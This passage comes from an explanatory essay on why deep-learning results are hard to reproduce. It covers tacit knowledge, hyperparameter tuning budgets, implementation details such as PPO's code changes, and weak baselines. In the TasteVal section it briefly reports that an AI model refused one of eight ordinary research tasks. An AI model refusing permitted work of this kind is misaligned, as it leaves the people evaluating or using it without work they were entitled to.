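Muon's users could also use what people already knew about AdamW. Jordan and colleagues say that only the learning rate and the weight decay, which controls how fast the weights shrink, usually need tuning. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, found a way to avoid most of that tuning. After Muon evens out the strengths, the typical entry in an update for an A × B matrix is about 1/√max(A, B), so larger matrices get smaller changes to each weight. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2√max(A, B), so the typical entry is about 0.2 whatever the matrix's shape,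 which is close to what AdamW produces. According to PyTorch, whose library now includes Muon, users can then keep the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW.

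## The view that much know-how cannot be put in a paper

Moonshot turned its experience with Muon into a single formula that anyone can copy. But some knowledge may be impossible to write down, however much time the author has. If so, longer deadlines and public code would solve only part of the problem, and people would still have to learn much by working with someone who has the skill. This view comes mostly from the philosophy and sociology of science, and the best-known evidence for it is about lasers.

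### Things people know but cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who used riding a bicycle as an example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). Cyclists balance through a complicated pattern of small movements, but they usually can't explain those movements and may even have a completely wrong idea of them.

Polanyi thought people can't fully put their know-how into words because they attend to one thing while relying on many others. A batter watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and will miss if they look at the bat instead. Recognition works the same way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they need practice with patients before they can diagnose it.

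Polanyi thought people could teach these skills without being able to put them fully into words. In his view, instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what they leave out, and the pupil then discovers something the teacher couldn't say. He accepted that a careful study of someone's movements can identify some of them, and that this can help in training. But he held that people can have a skill before anyone has described it, and that the description will always be incomplete. We can't infer from this how much a good description of how to train a neural network would leave out.

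### Seven laboratories and a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how such skills spread by following laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one could make another of the simplest type in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. He interviewed their members at length, and later people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

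It was easy to tell who had succeeded in building a laser. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

By 1974 much had been written about the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had all learned from a laboratory that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. People twice failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Another British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

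Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be shaped very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found it impossible. But a second British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

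In the Physics Today interview, Collins gave another example, a wire that had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a heavy component close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the wire too long. This detail had spread only through visits, but once someone notices it, they can write it down in one sentence.

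Collins acknowledged that the laser was probably an unusually good illustration. It was so new that scientists hadn't learned the necessary skills as students, and some later articles were much more helpful than the early ones. One gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory trying to follow it still began by phoning the authors, and then changed the electrode material.

Deep learning methods also change quickly, so the comparison with a new laser is reasonable. But researchers can copy a program exactly, which the laser builders couldn't do with a machine, so a newcomer can often reproduce a result without the skill that produced it. Newcomers are more likely to need that skill when they apply the method to a different network and some of the old settings stop working.

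### Why a detail stays unwritten

Collins later looked more closely at what people learn from such visits. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an unusually long time, with a quality factor, the usual measure of this, of up to 400 million. Nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that a group in Glasgow finally measured more than 100 million in June 1999, after a Moscow physicist had come to work with them twice.

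The visitor showed the Glasgow group, among other things, how to grease the silk thread that held the crystal by running it across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. Too much or too little grease spoiled the measurement, and the experimenters judged the amount by eye. The group used to accept a value if it stayed the same for a morning, but they learned patience from the visitor, who would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

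Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on in person:

- details that they conceal, or that a journal has no room for
- details that they don't mention because they don't realize the other person needs them
- things they have to show, such as the right amount of grease
- habits that matter without anyone knowing it, which a visitor picks up by imitation
- abilities that people use without knowing how, such as forming correct sentences in their native language, and may never be able to explain

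It seems that people can eventually write down most of the folk knowledge described so far. The value of Adam's epsilon takes up a few characters. People used the small constant that hid the benefit of Hang and colleagues' starting weights out of habit until somebody investigated it. Choi and colleagues relied on experience to choose which hyperparameters to search. The range they chose is easy to print, but the judgment behind a good choice is harder to explain.

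Collins also suggested that papers should report how hard a result was to get. In an invented example, the experimenters needed about 165 runs for their first success and now need about seven for each new sample. A reader who knew this would be less likely to give up after five runs. Deep learning papers could do much the same by reporting the tuning budget.

### The experimenters' regress

Anyone could see whether the laser worked, but in disputed research there may be no such clear test of success. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have used a large aluminum bar to detect gravitational waves, tiny disturbances in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, seminar slides on Collins's book *Changing Order*, Weber criticized all six experiments, and even his critics found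 fault with five of them.

Collins argued that the physicists faced a circular problem, which he called the experimenters' regress. They needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but the obvious way to check a detector was to see whether it gave the right result, and they disagreed about what the right result was. They relied instead on other grounds for trusting an experiment, such as the experimenter's reputation or the size of the laboratory. Collins concluded that no purely scientific standard could have decided the matter.

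Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, disputes this conclusion. His main reply, as summarized in Perovic (2017), *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, is that physicists can calibrate an instrument and so validate its results independently. Some of Weber's critics did this by sending electrical pulses into their bars, and their detectors seemed to be at least as sensitive as Weber's. Collins answered that the test works only if everyone agrees that a pulse at one end of a bar has the same effect as a gravitational wave acting on all of it. One researcher did question this, according to Feiten, but most of the physicists accepted the comparison, and by 1975 they largely agreed that Weber was wrong.

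A similar circle can arise when a group reimplements a new optimizer and finds no improvement. The inventors may reply that the group tuned it badly, and the most convincing evidence of good tuning would be the improvement in doubt. The group could calibrate its work by first reproducing a result that both sides accept, such as the baseline's published score. This would catch many bugs, but the inventors could still object that someone who can tune Adam may not know how to tune their optimizer. If their code is public, the group can run it first and then change one thing at a time until the improvement disappears. The circle is therefore hardest to escape when the group has only the paper.

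### Thirty-one people tune the same network

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested how much skill matters in deep learning by asking 31 people to tune the same network, which sorted photographs into ten classes. Participants had up to two hours to set 15 hyperparameters, 11 of which had default values, and they could watch the training and stop a run that looked bad. Everyone had the same kind of chip and the same seed, so only their choices differed. Altogether they tried 463 combinations, about 15 each. Anand and colleagues then trained each person's final choice ten times with different seeds and measured its accuracy on new photographs.

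People with more experience in deep learning tended to reach higher accuracy. The rank correlation between months of experience and accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. More experienced people also needed fewer tries to reach 50% accuracy. But even the experts' results differed by up to five percentage points, which could easily make one method look better than another in a paper.

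The study is small and covers only one network and one task. Anand and colleagues also report significant differences between novices, people with some experience and experts. But their test compares how widely scores vary within each group, so it doesn't show that experts scored higher on average. The correlation is better evidence that experience matters.

But the experiment doesn't show that the skill is tacit. The experienced participants were recruited through a deep learning course, where they could have learned a lot from ordinary instruction, while the novices had answered advertisements and emails. Most of the experienced participants also began with the default values, while novices tended to change them straight away. Everyone who started from the defaults ended with an accuracy above 50%, compared with an average of about 42% for settings picked at random. The advice to start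 from the defaults is easy to write down, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap would have remained if the novices had known it.

### What two guides put into writing

Two long guides were written to record this kind of advice. The five researchers and engineers who wrote one of them, Google's tuning guide, had seen experts get far better results than less skilled people who used superficially similar methods. They think this advice is rarely written down because researchers leave the process out of their papers to tell a cleaner story, engineers rarely have time to generalize from their work, and textbook authors prefer basic principles even when they know the practical side. These reasons have little to do with tacit knowledge.

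But Google's engineers also write that experts admit some of what they do may not be well justified. They didn't realize how many questions about their routine nobody had studied until they tried to write the guide. Like the laser builders, they had methods that worked but didn't always know which parts mattered.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. It criticizes published reports for showing only what worked and leaving out sudden jumps in the loss, late-night debugging and hidden bugs that spoil a run. The team had to restart one of its runs after training on a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the guide, writes in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

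The guide advises teams to design a model by starting from one that already works well, including its hyperparameters and optimizer, because other people have spent years finding the problems with it. Kimi K2, for instance, started from the design of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The team then tests one promising change at a time in small, fast runs. It keeps a change that improves the abilities it cares about, or that makes training faster or more stable without doing too much harm elsewhere, and compares the next change with the improved version. Hugging Face advises skipping any change that has no clear benefit for the model's intended use or its training.

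With ten possible changes, testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, while testing them one at a time takes eleven, including one for the starting model. But a team that tests changes one at a time can miss those that only work together, such as Hang and colleagues' smaller starting weights and smaller constant. It might well have rejected both.

A team following the procedure also has to work out which changes are promising. Hugging Face gives readers some help with this, but calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model once a year. So the guides show that people can write down far more than fits in a nine-page paper, but Hugging Face still expects its readers to need practice.

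### Recipes that people keep to themselves

Some know-how stays unpublished because its owners want to keep an advantage. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always gives enough to show that the authors have built the laser, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British laboratories let visitors look around and answered their questions, but some deliberately volunteered nothing. One scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". University laboratories saw each other as competitors, and one of them lost perhaps six months and £2,000 through a lack of cooperation over the electrodes. So concealment was partly why the laser builders couldn't rely on articles, and not all their failures are evidence of tacit knowledge.

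Companies that train large language models have much more money at stake. After OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, Hugging Face feared that only a few companies would know how to make such models. It organized a project in which dozens of contributors spent a year building an open model of similar size. It later helped build an open alternative to Codex, OpenAI's programming model, because Codex was closed. Hugging Face promotes open models, so it has an interest in this argument. Its account also doesn't show how much other companies hold back.

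Secrecy calls for different remedies. A company that keeps its recipe secret won't publish it just because its researchers have more time before a deadline, even though the recipe may be easy to write down. Employees who change jobs may take some of it with them, and competitors may discover it themselves, so secrecy doesn't necessarily slow the whole field.

### Research judgment without an apprenticeship

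Judging which experiment to run next seems the research skill most likely to be tacit. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in 20 language models and 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The eight new tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and training language models. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

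Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time a model and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

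Opus 5.5 never spent time in a laboratory with an experienced colleague. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text and code, and their developers then train them further on tasks with feedback. The result is strong evidence that people can acquire this judgment without personal contact, if what a model can learn is any guide to what a person can. But we can't tell from it how much the model learned from written records and how much from practice, which would be closer to an apprenticeship.

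It also doesn't show that anyone could write the judgment down as a set of rules. Opus 5.5's skill is stored in its weights, and the model may be no better at explaining it than a cyclist is at explaining how to balance. Polanyi claimed that people know things they cannot put into words, and the same could be true of language models.

Models don't always apply rules that people have written down, either. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, though doing so is some of the most common advice in the field.

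The tasks also had clear scores, unlike most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They found no truly new component in the 540 final submissions they examined from the models, or in any of the experts' submissions.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer by asking language models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. No human researchers did the same task, so the study can't show whether they would have done better.

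## How tuning and small implementation choices create or hide a gain

Good judgment about experiments and trying more settings both improve a method's score. Unequal tuning can therefore make a useless idea look good, and a missing detail can hide the gain from a sound one. Researchers have measured both effects, sometimes by rerunning many of a field's methods with equal tuning.

### The best of n trials

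Suppose a researcher tries n settings at random and keeps the best score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the score to expect. Let V be the score from one random trial, where higher is better. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

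E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all the scores v that occur.

Suppose nine out of ten settings score 80 and the tenth scores 84. One randomly chosen setting scores 80.4 on average. With ten random trials, the chance that all of them score 80 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the expected best score is 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 84, or about 82.6. That is more than two points higher, with no change to the method.

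Real scores usually vary more smoothly. Suppose two methods are identical except for their names, and their scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 10 trials is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. A researcher who gives the "baseline" 10 trials and the "new method" 100 can expect to report scores of about 80.8 and 81.3, a half-point gain that comes entirely from the extra trials.

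This researcher would also win the comparison about 91% of the time, because each of the 110 trials is equally likely to be the best one and 100 of them belong to the "new method".

Whether the extra half point is useful depends on what differed between the trials. If the hyperparameters differed, the winning settings may really be better, and other people can copy them. But it would be a mistake to credit the new method, because the baseline would have gained just as much from the same search. If only the seed differed, anyone who retrains the network with a new seed should expect a score of about 80.

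### How the winner depends on the tuning budget

Dodge's group suggests plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. This takes no extra experiments, because researchers already have the scores from their search. In one example, the group compared logistic regression, a simple and much older statistical method, with a neural network on sorting sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Each method got 50 trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network was better after that. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, so a table with only those scores would have misled a reader who had time for five trials.

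The group also looked at ELMo, a network that represents each word according to its context. An earlier study had found that it was better to keep ELMo's weights fixed when using it for a new task than to train them further. Dodge's group found the same for budgets between about six hours and one day. Further training did better with ten days, and it was best not to use ELMo at all with less than two hours.

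The same curves give a rough idea of how much tuning went into a published score. BiDAF, a network that answers questions about a text, was published without an account of how it was tuned. Dodge's group needed 55 random trials, or 18 days on one chip, before the expected best score matched the published one. Another paper introduced the SciTail dataset and a new model, which it compared with three others. Matching the published scores took about 2 trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the new model. With a larger budget, all four models beat their published scores. These figures don't estimate what the original researchers spent, because an experienced person can skip many of the poor settings that a random search tries. The 18 days is closer to what a newcomer might need.

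Dodge's group estimated the probabilities in its formula from the trials it had run. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the expected best score too low on average. With 25 observed trials and n = 25, the calculation is equivalent to drawing 25 times from those trials with replacement, which misses the best trial with probability (24/25)²⁵, or about 36%. Tang and colleagues remove the bias by averaging the best score over all groups of n different trials. Their simulations compared a simple network with an LSTM, a text-processing design from 1997, which was harder to tune but eventually performed better. With 25 trials, the original estimate wrongly ranked the simple network higher when n was between 20 and 25.

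### An old language model with equal tuning

Lipton and Steinhardt used the LSTM as their example of a method that better tuning rescued. The study they cited, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), compared the LSTM with two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues gave the three designs the same number of weights and used an automatic tuner to set six or seven hyperparameters for each. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

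The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text that many researchers used as a benchmark. Lower is better.

| Design | Published result | Result after tuning, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million weights) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million weights) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. The tuned version has four layers instead of the published version's two, but a tuned two-layer LSTM reached 59.6, so the extra layers explain little of the change. Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 between two models is statistically solid. The LSTM's lead over NAS is only slightly larger than that.

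On a second benchmark, Wikitext-2, the tuned LSTM came first with 65.9, ahead of NAS at 69.8 and the highway network at 75.6. But when Melis and colleagues trained the LSTM with the hyperparameters that had worked best on the Penn Treebank, it scored 76.3, which would have put it last.

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which would explain why it improved by only about 3 points while the LSTM improved by more than 10. On a third benchmark, where the networks predicted single characters, the LSTM and the highway network were practically tied. That result is weaker evidence because Melis and colleagues trained the networks for only about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had.

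### Image generators and image search

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested seven of the many proposed versions, which had different losses, on four image datasets using nearly the same underlying networks. They tried 100 random settings of each version on each dataset, then trained the best setting 50 more times with different seeds. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single chip.

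Lucic and colleagues concluded that most versions can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none was consistently better than one of the two original versions. Their results are less uniform than this suggests. They used FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On photographs of faces, the original version scored 55.0 and a newer one, WGAN-GP, 30.0. The standard deviations between seeds were only 3.3 and 1.0, so luck can't explain the gap. On handwritten digits, the original did better, scoring 6.8 to WGAN-GP's 20.3.

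Another version, WGAN, had a better average than the original on all four datasets, though sometimes only slightly, so someone with plenty of computing power might reasonably prefer it. But it was more sensitive when Lucic and colleagues narrowed the range of settings on one dataset and used that range on the others, so someone with little computing power might be better off with the original. The versions still differed after equal tuning, but none was best for everyone. Lucic and colleagues add that larger networks and more complex images might reveal bigger differences.

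Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. The methods differ mainly in their loss. One of the oldest, the contrastive loss from 2006, pulls pairs of similar images together and pushes different ones apart. Researchers who proposed newer methods often claimed more than twice its accuracy. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning each, then trained each method ten times with its best settings.

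Each method's score, from 0 to 100, measured how well an image's nearest neighbors matched its class. The contrastive loss was 0.2 points behind the best method on pictures of birds, 3.0 behind on products and 3.2 behind on cars. On cars, the best method scored 28.1 against 24.9 for the contrastive loss, an improvement of about 13%. So the newer losses did improve results, but by far less than their papers had claimed.

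Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the rest to choices unrelated to the new losses. A widely cited 2017 paper used a better network than its competitors did. Before any training on the car pictures, that network found a correct nearest neighbor 43.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the older one. Most authors also checked their progress on the test data and reported the best score they saw, which is another way to take the best of n.

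Other choices made the old losses look bad. An influential 2016 implementation of the contrastive loss used half as many pairs as there were images in the batch, so a batch of 32 images would give 16 of the 496 possible pairs. The same researchers set the margin, the main hyperparameter of another old loss, to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Later authors often copied the resulting low scores instead of rerunning the old losses.

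Some details never made it into the papers. For example, the code for one 2019 method keeps certain layers fixed during training, which adds 2 points on the bird pictures, according to a comment in the code. Anyone who reimplemented the method from the paper would have lost those 2 points. That loss is several times the gap between the contrastive loss and the best method on that dataset, though the two differences are measured with different scores.

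Giving every method the same settings can also hide a gain, because a setting may suit some methods better than others. In their main experiments, Musgrave and colleagues trained every method on batches of 32 images, and a 2019 method called FastAP came near the bottom. When they repeated the experiment on the bird pictures with batches of 256, FastAP did about as well as the others.

### Ten runs of the same program

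In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The agent's actions determine what data it learns from next, so an accident early in training can have large effects later.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) used the TRPO algorithm to teach a simulated animal, HalfCheetah, to run. The researchers trained it ten times with identical hyperparameters but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so such a small p-value is less surprising if somebody looked at several splits. Still, a researcher who happened to get one group for a new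 method and the other for the baseline would have reported a convincing gain.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some authors also ran more seeds than they reported and kept only the best. If scores are normally distributed, averaging the best five of ten runs instead of all ten raises the result by about 0.74 standard deviations.

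The choice of implementation made an even larger difference. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on the HalfCheetah task, with networks of the same size, and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the same three got 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so the one that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper. An author could have used any of the three as the TRPO baseline.

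Network size mattered too. PPO, a newer algorithm, scored 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 when Henderson and colleagues enlarged the layers to 400 and 300 units and left the other settings alone. They suggest that the larger network needs a different learning rate or a tighter limit on each update. If so, someone who tried only the larger network would have blamed PPO for poor results caused by the settings.

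### Separating PPO's idea from its code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares PPO with TRPO, the algorithm it was designed to improve on, to separate the effect of PPO's main idea from that of the details in its code.

Both algorithms try to keep each update from changing the agent's policy too much. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent calculates an update from experience collected with its current policy, and if the policy changes too much, that experience is no longer a good guide to whether the change helps. TRPO limits the average change in the action probabilities, which takes a fair amount of extra calculation.

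PPO has a simpler rule. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" moves any value of ρ outside the range to its nearest end. Engstrom and colleagues used ε = 0.2. For a good action, with A above zero, this quantity stops growing once the new policy makes the action 20% more likely, so there is nothing to gain from a bigger change. People widely believed that this clipping was the reason PPO did better than TRPO.

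PPO's standard code contains nine changes that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. The code divides the rewards by a running estimate of their spread, uses special starting weights, lowers Adam's learning rate during training on some tasks, and limits how far the agent's predictions of future reward can move in one update. It also clips the rewards, rescales and clips the agent's observations, clips the gradient, and uses the hyperbolic tangent function between layers. None of these changes depends on PPO's main idea, and researchers could add nearly all of them to TRPO.

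Engstrom and colleagues did that. They also wrote a version of PPO without the changes, tuned all four programs, and trained at least 80 agents for each result. The table shows the average rewards on three simulated robots.

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
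| PPO with the code changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Engstrom and colleagues compared the largest effect of adding the code changes while keeping the algorithm the same with the largest effect of switching algorithms while keeping the code changes the same. Adding the code changes had the larger effect on each robot, at 557 versus 242 on Walker2d, 421 versus 99 on Hopper and 444 versus 224 on Humanoid. The 224 on Humanoid is in TRPO's favor, because TRPO with the code changes beat PPO with them.

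The share of PPO's gain that comes from the code changes depends on the order of the steps. On Walker2d, PPO with the code changes earns 501 more reward than plain TRPO. If we switch from TRPO to PPO first, the reward falls by 56, and the code changes then add 557. If we make the code changes first, they add 259, and switching to PPO adds another 242. When we average the two orders, the code changes account for about 81% of the lead on Walker2d, 84% on Hopper, and more than the whole lead on Humanoid.

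A researcher who reimplemented PPO without the code changes would have lost 15% to 17% of the reward on each robot, even with careful tuning. On Walker2d, they would have found PPO slightly worse than TRPO and might have dropped it. If they had used the public code instead, they would have reproduced the gain and probably credited it to clipping.

Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping and kept a selection of the code changes. PPO then scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as the full version, and 2,371 on Hopper, slightly less. On Walker2d it scored 2,867, 13% less. They conclude that clipping often isn't needed for good results, but the Walker2d result suggests that it sometimes helps. The version without clipping also had an advantage, because they searched for its best combination of code changes but gave the full version only the standard one.

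Clipping also didn't limit the updates as people had assumed. At the start of each update the new and old policies are identical, so every ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. If that step is too large, ρ can jump far outside the range, where the clipped formula has zero gradient and can't bring it back. In the experiments, the largest values of ρ regularly exceeded the limit. Clipping was supposed to control how far the policy moved, but that distance also depended partly on the code changes.

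Engstrom and colleagues were able to test every combination of only four of the nine changes, so it is unclear how much each of the other five contributed. Of those four, the learning-rate schedule, the reward scaling and the starting weights had clear effects. The networks were small and all the tasks involved simulated robots, so the results could differ for larger networks or other tasks.

### How common such gains are

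Nobody knows what share of the gains reported in deep learning comes from tuning and code. Researchers usually recheck a field because they already doubt its results, and a study that overturns several years of progress is probably easier to publish than one that confirms it. The language models, GANs, image-search methods and robots were therefore not a random sample, and we can't infer the rate for the whole field from the favorable cases among them.

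Several of these studies also compared very similar methods. Lucic's group and Musgrave's group each kept the network almost unchanged and varied mainly the loss. But Musgrave's group also credits deep networks with dramatic improvements in nearly every area of computer vision. Better tuning of an older method is much less likely to explain improvements that large.

To estimate how often unequal tuning explains a reported gain, somebody would have to pick papers at random, tune the new method and the baseline equally, and measure how much of each gain remained. Dodge's group picked 50 papers at random from a 2018 conference on language processing, but checked only what their authors had reported. Of these papers, 74% included at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% included the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Readers could therefore often copy some of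 the best settings, but could seldom tell whether the baseline had been tuned as thoroughly as the new method.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues tuned ten optimizers for language models separately at several model sizes. Earlier authors had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Careful tuning therefore reduced the gain without removing it, and Muon was among the optimizers that kept an advantage. Wen and colleagues also found that good hyperparameters for one optimizer can be poor for another, so giving every optimizer the same settings isn't a fair test either.

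*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found similar problems in mathematics tests of language models. Scores changed with the seed, the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, and even the hardware and software. One popular test, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score from one attempt to the next is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. Under standardized conditions, most of the reinforcement learning methods tested brought much smaller improvements than originally reported, while training on worked solutions held up better.

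Tuning was still hard to trace in 2026, at least in relational learning, which makes predictions from databases with several linked tables. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) examined methods tested on the RelBench benchmark. For one of these methods, RelGNN, the team released trained models for each task but not the code that trained them. The models differ in nine hyperparameters, and the values used could form more than 25,000 combinations. Neither the RelGNN paper nor its code explains how the team chose among these, and public requests for an explanation had gone unanswered. The team had compared these tuned models with published results for an untuned version of an older method, GraphSAGE.

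Hayler and colleagues reran RelGNN and GraphSAGE with limited tuning, up to 10 trials for RelGNN and 4 for GraphSAGE. They ranked the methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts the share of wins. With RelGNN's originally reported scores, RelGNN was rated 1,949 and GraphSAGE 1,691. In the rerun, RelGNN fell to 1,503 while GraphSAGE rose slightly to 1,714. RelGNN would therefore be expected to beat GraphSAGE on about 23% of tasks, down from about 82%.

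A small detail in how programs load the data also had a large effect. RelBench hides everything that happened after a fixed date, but some researchers use their own loading code, which lets a model see later events up to the moment of each prediction. This makes no difference on most of the databases, but on one about motor racing, where the test covers several years, the same model lost more than ten points on two tasks under RelBench's rule.

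Hayler and colleagues work with Prior Labs, a company whose model came first among the methods with standardized tuning, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They also had to reimplement RelGNN, so part of its drop could come from mistakes or missing details in their version. They think the main reason for the drop is that 10 trials were too few for a method with so many settings. Those trials did improve RelGNN over its default settings on 15 of the 21 tasks. A longer search might recover more of the published score, but outsiders can't know how long it would need to be until the original authors explain how they tuned it.

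## How weak comparison with earlier work misleads

RelGNN compared its tuned network with an untuned GraphSAGE, which made the older method look worse than it was. Authors can also leave the strongest older method out of the comparison, or fail to say which part of their method is new. Any of these faults can lead readers to drop an older idea that works, or to credit the wrong part of a new method.

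### How readers reach the wrong conclusion

Suppose a new method scores 84 in a table where two older ones score 80 and 81. A third older method would have scored 85, but the table omits it. Readers who want the best method will choose the new one. The next group to publish will need to beat 84, and will probably compare its work with the methods in this table. After a few more papers, hardly anyone mentions the missing method, although nobody showed that it was worse.

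If the authors had included that method with poor settings, it might have scored 79. This could do more damage than leaving it out, because the table would then seem to contain evidence against the method. Someone who thinks of trying it will find that somebody apparently already has. Later authors may also copy the 79 instead of rerunning the method, as happened with the old losses for image search.

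Suppose a method combines an old idea with a small change, and only the old idea helps. Authors who don't discuss the earlier work may never test the old idea on its own, so readers will credit the change for the improvement and copy it into their own programs. They will also cite the new paper for the old idea, and may miss a better version in earlier papers.

The proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track describes disputes like these over two papers that won awards at ICML, another large conference. The 2022 winner presented a way to train accurate models while protecting the privacy of the people in the data. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive alternative and that a standard method did better. The 2023 winner, D-Adaptation, is an optimizer that needs no hand-picked learning rate. Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, said that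 the optimizer's core contribution was eight years old and that similar algorithms with stronger guarantees already existed. The proposal doesn't include a reply from D-Adaptation's inventors.

### Simple methods for recommending films

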